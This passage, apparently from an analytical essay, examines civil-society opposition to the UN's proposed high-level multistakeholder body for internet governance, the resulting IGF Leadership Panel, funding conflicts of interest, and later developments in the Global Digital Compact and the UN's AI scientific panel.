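If Enhanced Cooperation is the proper place for making policy, the remedy is to finally create it. The signatories asked Guterres to begin a formal consultation on doing so. IT for Change's submission to the first working group had already described a form it could take, drawn from a joint position of 43 organisations. Governments would decide policy in a new UN body, either a committee of the General Assembly or a more autonomous agency. Each stakeholder constituency would choose an advisory group through a formal process. The body would help negotiate a Framework Convention on the Internet, which, like the climate convention, would set general principles first and leave specific agreements for later. Part of the fees that domain name owners pay could fund the body.

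In its own answers, IT for Change explained why the advisers would differ in standing. It said civil society groups can represent people whom governments neglect, as long as the groups keep showing real links to those people, but should have no vote or veto. Companies, in its view, bring useful expertise about markets but represent only their shareholders. IT for Change thought most multistakeholder models confuse expertise with representation.

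Singh's 2016 submission also cites as a model the digital policy committee of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In that committee, governments decide after extensive discussion with all stakeholders. Singh reasoned that OECD members would find it harder to oppose this method at the UN because they use it themselves. India proposed a similar UN committee in 2011, but it met strong opposition because it would also have overseen the internet's technical bodies. Singh would have dropped that function, and preferred a full agency to a committee because developing countries need research and support as well as representation.

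Governments have been free to create such a body since 2005 and have not done so. UNCTAD records that a speaker at one meeting of the second working group said it would be unfair to expect the group to settle the question of a UN body when the General Assembly could not. The signatories answer this objection by saying that the process remains open, since the Assembly called for "continued dialogue" on it in 2015 and again in 2020. Continued dialogue keeps the subject on the agenda but does not require anyone to set up an institution. It is also a weak reason to block other proposals, because a mandate that nobody can agree how to use would then stop everything else as well.

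Civil society was also divided. Best Bits, a civil society network, agreed that nobody had adequately carried out the mandate, but thought an intergovernmental treaty was the wrong way to begin. The Internet Democracy Project's *Our submission to the CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* argues that Enhanced Cooperation is "not the domain only of governments", citing the role that the Tunis Agenda gives other stakeholders. IT for Change could accept that wording, since its advisory groups would have a role too, but the two organisations disagree about how large a role other stakeholders should have.

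Singh's best answer is to ask where a developing country can turn today if it has trouble with how a global company handles its people's data. Ministries can try trade talks or approach the company itself, but neither is a good substitute. Singh also pointed out that companies fill the gap themselves, as six of the largest digital corporations had recently done by founding the Partnership on AI to develop best practices.

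The objection about rights is harder to answer. Ray (2019), in *The UNSG High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation outlines the challenge*, lists Sudan, India, Ethiopia, China and Venezuela among the countries where governments blocked the internet, restricted access or removed content in the first half of 2019. Ray argues that states do not represent the interests of all their citizens, least of all the minorities they persecute. IT for Change admits that many governments, perhaps all, are not fully democratic. It still prefers them because they offer the only form of representation that anyone can currently verify. Ray is no more hopeful about multistakeholder forums, where persecuted minorities lack bargaining power and groups need money and organisation to keep attending.

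Singh dismissed the fear of "UN control" by comparing the proposed agency to the World Health Organization, which does not run national health policy. The agency would do research, develop norms and help negotiate treaties, which would need consensus. The comparison addresses the worry that the UN would take over the internet, but it is less reassuring about the norms, which repressive governments would help write. It also slightly weakens the case against IGF Plus, since most of the agency's output would be non-binding too. If non-binding norms are powerful enough to make companies' role in the incubator dangerous, then censoring governments' role in a UN agency is dangerous for the same reason. Consensus would let a democratic state block a bad treaty, but it would also let the home country of the large platforms block a good one.

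Alongside its support for IGF Plus, APC proposed a middle option, an annual dialogue among governments that would discuss internet policy without taking decisions. It would be linked to the IGF and perhaps attached to the UN's science and technology commission. In 2025, member states asked the IGF to work on something similar. Such a dialogue is much easier to agree on than a new agency, and governments that distrust each other might get used to talking there. But it could not rule on a country's complaint about a platform.

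## The 2020 Roadmap and the campaign against a high-level body

In the Roadmap, a UN report to the General Assembly, Guterres noted "momentum" behind IGF Plus and listed seven ideas for making the IGF more useful. Most were modest, such as a narrower agenda, a track for ministers or parliamentarians, and better publicity. The first, which was more ambitious, was to create a "strategic and empowered multi-stakeholder high-level body" that would build on the experience of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which plans the IGF's annual programme. The body would take up urgent issues and organise the follow-up to the IGF's debates. It would also "relay proposed policy approaches and recommendations" from the IGF to institutions that set norms or make decisions. Guterres supported all seven ideas and intended to implement them "as appropriate".

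Guterres did not explain what powers the body would have. Someone would have to choose which recommendations it relayed, and addressing urgent issues could mean anything from issuing a press statement to setting norms. Guterres wrote that governments "remain at the centre" of digital cooperation, but also that the UN should engage companies "from the beginning".

### The options paper and the question of paid seats

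Germany and the United Arab Emirates were responsible for consulting on the panel's three models, and their discussions reached more than 100 countries. EuroDIG, Europe's regional internet governance forum, records that Guterres received their final paper on 3 September 2020. Their draft of 20 July, *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), described the high-level body in more detail. It would be a small leadership group, "similar to an executive committee", with business leaders and academics among its members. The group would comment on the IGF's outcomes, build links to other forums and advise the MAG on strategy. The alternative was to strengthen the MAG without creating a new body.

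The draft also weakened one part of IGF Plus. One of the best-supported ideas was to develop the IGF's existing working groups instead of setting up a Policy Incubator. But the two governments also wanted the IGF to propose "soft law or norm-building instruments", such as policy recommendations, to give governments and companies more reason to attend. Soft law consists of non-binding norms that national authorities consult when they write their own rules. Critics who suspected that the IGF was moving towards policy-making could have cited this proposal.

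The draft recommends a professional fundraising unit and larger contributions from those who profit from the internet, "in particular large companies". The German Federal Foreign Office, in *Grasping the opportunities of digital technology* (2020), also mentions contributions from states and major digital enterprises. The draft warns of "the risk of undue influence" and recommends that the IGF secretariat track donations openly. It lists more UN money for the IGF only among the alternatives for further discussion.

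The draft never ties a seat on the leadership group to a donation. Its closest proposal is a "membership fee", with exemptions for marginalised groups, small civil society organisations, and small and developing countries. The two governments did not say what fee-payers would be members of, but they probably meant the IGF, since the proposal is in a chapter on funding the forum as a whole.

The accusation of "pay to play" rests on a different document, *Some ideas on how to operationalize the MHLB* (2020), in which members of the MAG Working Group on IGF Strengthening and Strategy set out three ways to build the body in September 2020. The first was a separate body of about 25 ministers and heads of organisations, the second a leadership team of five or six people inside a reformed MAG, and the third a joint structure of about 50 people in two tiers. The working group wrote that the first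 option would probably give some senior members "a bigger incentive to consider funding the IGF Secretariat", but added "without making this a requirement at all".

That sentence is unwise in a plan for a UN body. It shows a hope of raising money from the people given seats, and a selector who shares that hope might prefer rich candidates. But it expressly rules out payment as a condition, and it belongs to only one of three options. The critics were right to object to the incentive, but they wrongly described it as a link between getting a seat and paying for one.

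The working group's account of the body's tasks gave them better evidence. Under the first option, the body could not take decisions for the IGF or act as its "gatekeeper", but it could give "strategic feedback" on draft policy recommendations before they went out. The second option excluded even critical commentary on policy decisions. The working group had therefore seen the difference between passing on recommendations and shaping them, and had left both possibilities open.

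### The open letter of March 2021

The UN held a public consultation on the body on 22 February 2021, which 226 people attended. According to the IGF's *Open Consultation on the Proposed Multi-stakeholder High-level Body* (2021), Yu Ping Chan of the UN technology envoy's office told them that nobody had ever meant the body to be separate from the IGF. On 5 March, Singh circulated the open letter addressed to Guterres in an email headed *Big Tech governing Big Tech* (2021), and asked for endorsements within three days. More than 170 organisations had endorsed it by 9 March, and in June a speaker for the Just Net Coalition claimed over 200.

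Besides arguing from the WSIS mandate, the signatories objected to the body's timing and funding. Governments in the United States, Europe and developing countries were facing calls to regulate large technology companies. The signatories argued that a new body on which those companies sat as equals would help the companies resist regulation, and described it in the letter's best-known phrase as "a Big Tech led body for Global Governance of Big Tech".

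The letter, as ALAI reproduces it, states that the body "will rely largely on private (i.e. corporate) funding". The evidence for this in its second annex is thin. The panel had encouraged all stakeholders to contribute, including governments, and Guterres had asked for an "innovative and viable fundraising strategy, as promoted by the round table". The signatories wrote that no document seemed to be available on what the round table had promoted. Yet the options paper, which came out of the consultations on that recommendation, has a chapter on funding, and the German foreign ministry had linked to the paper six months earlier. That chapter would have helped the signatories show that the UN wanted corporate money, but not that such money would make up most of the budget.

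IT for Change was a little more careful about alleging a pay-to-play model under its own name than in the joint letter. Its campaign page, *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans*, and Singh's email both refer to "strong hints" of such a model, while the letter alleges that the main proposal "suggests linking gaining a seat on it with providing funding support". But the campaign page is as categorical as the letter about private funding.

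The signatories made three requests of Guterres:

1. He should shelve the High-Level Multistakeholder Body.
2. He should confine "digital cooperation" to helping UN agencies use technology and to policy dialogue, and exclude any substantive role in making policy.
3. He should open a new, formal consultation on a democratic system for governing digital technology, under the WSIS guidelines and free of corporate interests.

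Gurumurthy and Chami criticised the Roadmap separately in a 2021 paper, *Towards a Global Digital Constitutionalism*. They judged that it had failed, and the alternative they named in their title was constitutionalism, which ordinarily means that basic rules bind whoever holds power. If they meant it in this sense, abolishing the high-level body would not have been enough for them, because the UN would still lack such rules for the digital economy.

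### The organisations that wanted the Roadmap to work

Other civil society groups had welcomed the Roadmap. In October 2020 nine organisations, including Access Now, the Internet Society and the World Wide Web Foundation, congratulated Guterres on it in a letter that APC published. They had taken part in the process from the start and promised to help carry out the Roadmap. Their complaint was that the UN had consulted too few people on its choice of a technology envoy.

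APC's support for the high-level body was qualified. In its comments on the options paper, APC wanted an empowered body to connect discussion with decisions, but feared a "top-down approach" cut off from the people who make up the IGF. It also asked for an open discussion of power and conflicts of interest. It called voluntary funding "woefully insufficient" and doubted that IGF Plus could succeed without a radically different approach to funding.

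Two weeks after the open letter, eight of the nine organisations joined eight others in a second statement, APC's *Consultations on the interpretation of paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap* (2021). They asked for a cost-benefit analysis before the UN created any new body. They said such a body should be the MAG's equal, take no decisions for the IGF community and stay within the Tunis Agenda. They also wanted it to help address the growing power of large technology companies.

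Despite their slogans, both camps wanted to keep the new body from making policy, and both worried about corporate power. They disagreed over whether written limits on the body would hold. APC and its allies thought a well-designed body could strengthen the IGF, while the Just Net Coalition's side expected any such body to outgrow its limits as long as governments had nowhere else to make digital policy.

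### The UN's answer

Guterres does not appear to have answered the letter in writing, but UN officials responded to its objections at an online briefing on 14 June 2021. By then, the IGF's *Proposed Approach for the Multistakeholder High-level Body* had proposed that the body advise the Secretary-General, act as an "informational bridge" between the IGF and other institutions, and help raise funds.

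Sean O'Siochru of Nexus Research Cooperative, one of the letter's initiators, gave the strongest version of the funding objection, which is that fundraising may influence recommendations if the same people do both. Even if nobody buys a seat, any member, including one from an NGO, has a reason to go easy on a platform company that they hope will fund next year's secretariat.

Singh, speaking for IT for Change, said it was probably the first time that private funds would pay for a UN advisory group. That is doubtful, since the Ford Foundation and the Robert Bosch Stiftung had helped pay for the 2018 panel. Singh also conceded, in a point not in the letter, that once governments had their own policy process, a body that carried messages to it from the IGF would be no problem. The Just Net Coalition's speaker, identified only as Anita in the IGF transcript, opposed any new body.

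The officials replied that they did not foresee the body becoming a source of soft law and could not see where the idea had come from. They said that the IGF's trust fund would pay for the body, as it already did for the MAG, and that member states contributed "quite heavily" to the fund, but they gave no figures. This was a fair answer to the claim that companies would supply most of the money, but it did not address O'Siochru's point.

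Others besides the critics expected the body to have a policy role. Vint Cerf, who had sat on the 2018 panel and was speaking in a personal capacity, understood it as a way to turn the IGF's discussions into "policy recommendations and observations". The head of NIXI, which runs India's internet exchanges, asked how the body's recommendations would become obligatory for countries. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official and critic of multistakeholder governance, pointed out that soft law depends on where national authorities look for guidance. A body can therefore become a source of soft law without anyone planning it.

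Governments were also split. Germany supported the body on condition that its output stayed non-binding. Canada opposed it as a top-down structure and wanted a small committee within the MAG. According to the IGF's summary of the meeting, *Briefing update on the proposed approach* (2021), some participants recalled that this had been the most popular option in the previous consultation and asked why the UN had gone against it. The officials promised to review such points carefully.

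### From high-level body to Leadership Panel

The first request failed, as Guterres went ahead with the body under a new name, the IGF Leadership Panel. He appointed ten people to it in August 2022, UN News reported in *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*. Its terms of reference, reproduced in the panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025), still describe it as "strategic" and "empowered", and it is separate from the MAG.

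The body's powers are narrower than those words suggest. It gives strategic advice on the IGF, promotes the forum, supports fundraising and exchanges the IGF's "outputs" with other institutions. The terms omit the Roadmap's phrase about relaying policy recommendations, and they do not let members draft norms, monitor policies or decide anything for governments. In substance, this meets much of the second request, at least for this body, though the terms do not include the explicit ban on policy work that the signatories had asked for.

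Governments, companies, the technical community and civil society have two seats each, and two more go to prominent individuals. The Secretary-General appoints these ten members for two years after a public call for nominations. Representatives of three host countries, the MAG's chair and the UN technology envoy also serve because of the positions they hold. Companies therefore have two of the fifteen seats, and governments have five.

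The terms also rule out paid seats by requiring "no relationship between membership of the Panel and financial contributions" to the IGF's work. It is hard to tell whether the campaign brought this about, but the design that the UN presented in June 2021 had no such rule.

A rule of that kind covers little, as later events showed. The IGF lists Cerf as the Leadership Panel's chair and as a co-designer of the internet's basic protocols. The two private-sector seats went to the head of the telecoms group e& and a former chair of the International Chamber of Commerce's board, so no large American platform holds one. But Cerf worked for Google, and the panel's minutes record him telling members in January 2025 that he had "facilitated a $500k donation from Google" (IGF Leadership Panel, 2025).

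No evidence suggests that Google paid for Cerf to become chair or received anything in return for its money. Cerf had held the post for years by then, and Google had supported the IGF's secretariat since before the Leadership Panel existed. But half a million dollars is about a sixth of what the panel thinks the secretariat needs each year, which is $3 million. Cerf, who helps choose the IGF's priorities, arranged for his employer, which has a large stake in them, to pay part of the IGF's costs. This is the conflict of interest that O'Siochru described, and the panel's terms of reference permit it because they make finding new donors part of members' role.

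The signatories' larger prediction, that the body would become the apex of global digital governance and "sound the death knell" of multilateral decision-making, has not come true so far. The Leadership Panel credits itself with a statement of values called "The Internet We Want", more visibility for the IGF and more money. It has also had some privileged access. During the twenty-year review of WSIS, the two diplomats leading the negotiations invited its members and those of the MAG to form an informal sounding board, which discussed Enhanced Cooperation among other subjects. The governments then negotiated the text themselves.

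### The Compact, the WSIS review and the AI panel

The Global Digital Compact of 2024 grew out of the same digital cooperation agenda that the signatories had tried to confine, but it came closer to what IT for Change wanted because governments negotiated it in the General Assembly. Leading figures from the technical community objected to this process in an open letter of 1 July 2024, which circulated as *Open Letter from IETF Re* (2024). They complained that states were writing the Compact with only weak participation by anyone else, and feared that the result would be disconnected from the internet as people experience it. They asked the UN to keep to the multistakeholder practice that, in their view, had made the internet a success.

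The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes IT for Change, answered them in a piece that APC published. The Forum called the Compact process "a beacon of hope, however small" against the capture of digital markets by large companies. It denied that internet governance had ever been fully inclusive, and traced many present problems to a "cyberlibertarian vision of yesteryear". It argued that governments have a positive role in securing human rights, beyond dealing with harm and abuse.

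Both sides agreed that governments were in charge of the Compact but disagreed about whether that was a fault. The Forum's reply also marks a change in tone since 2021. In it, the Forum endorsed the call by NETmundial+10, a 2024 multistakeholder conference in São Paulo, for processes that take account of differences in power between participants. The Forum was therefore seeking to improve multistakeholder processes, which the open letter had mostly treated as a route to corporate control. However, a coalition wrote the reply, and IT for Change may have preferred stronger wording.

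The Compact partly met the third request. It gave governments a negotiation but created no permanent institution where a developing country could raise the next problem. The WSIS review of December 2025 did not create one either, and it left Enhanced Cooperation without a dedicated institution. Making the IGF permanent has not solved its funding problem. *Beyond permanence* (2026), a paper that builds on a MAG working group's webinar of April 2026, still lists "stable, predictable funding" among the forum's needs.

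The dispute later extended to artificial intelligence. In the Roadmap, Guterres planned an advisory body on AI that would include "interested companies" alongside governments, UN agencies, universities and civil society. In the Compact, governments instead chose a scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members are experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, so governments have a say in the membership that they never had with the 2018 panel or the Leadership Panel.

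While governments were designing the UN's body of experts in 2025, IT for Change's side called for the exclusion of industry-backed actors. This demand was narrower than those of 2021, since IT for Change's side now accepted such a body and focused on who its members would be and who was paying them. The exclusion would also cover people whom a list of stakeholder groups would miss, such as a professor whose laboratory depends on a technology company. The resolution, however, makes company employees eligible and allows up to two members with the same affiliation.
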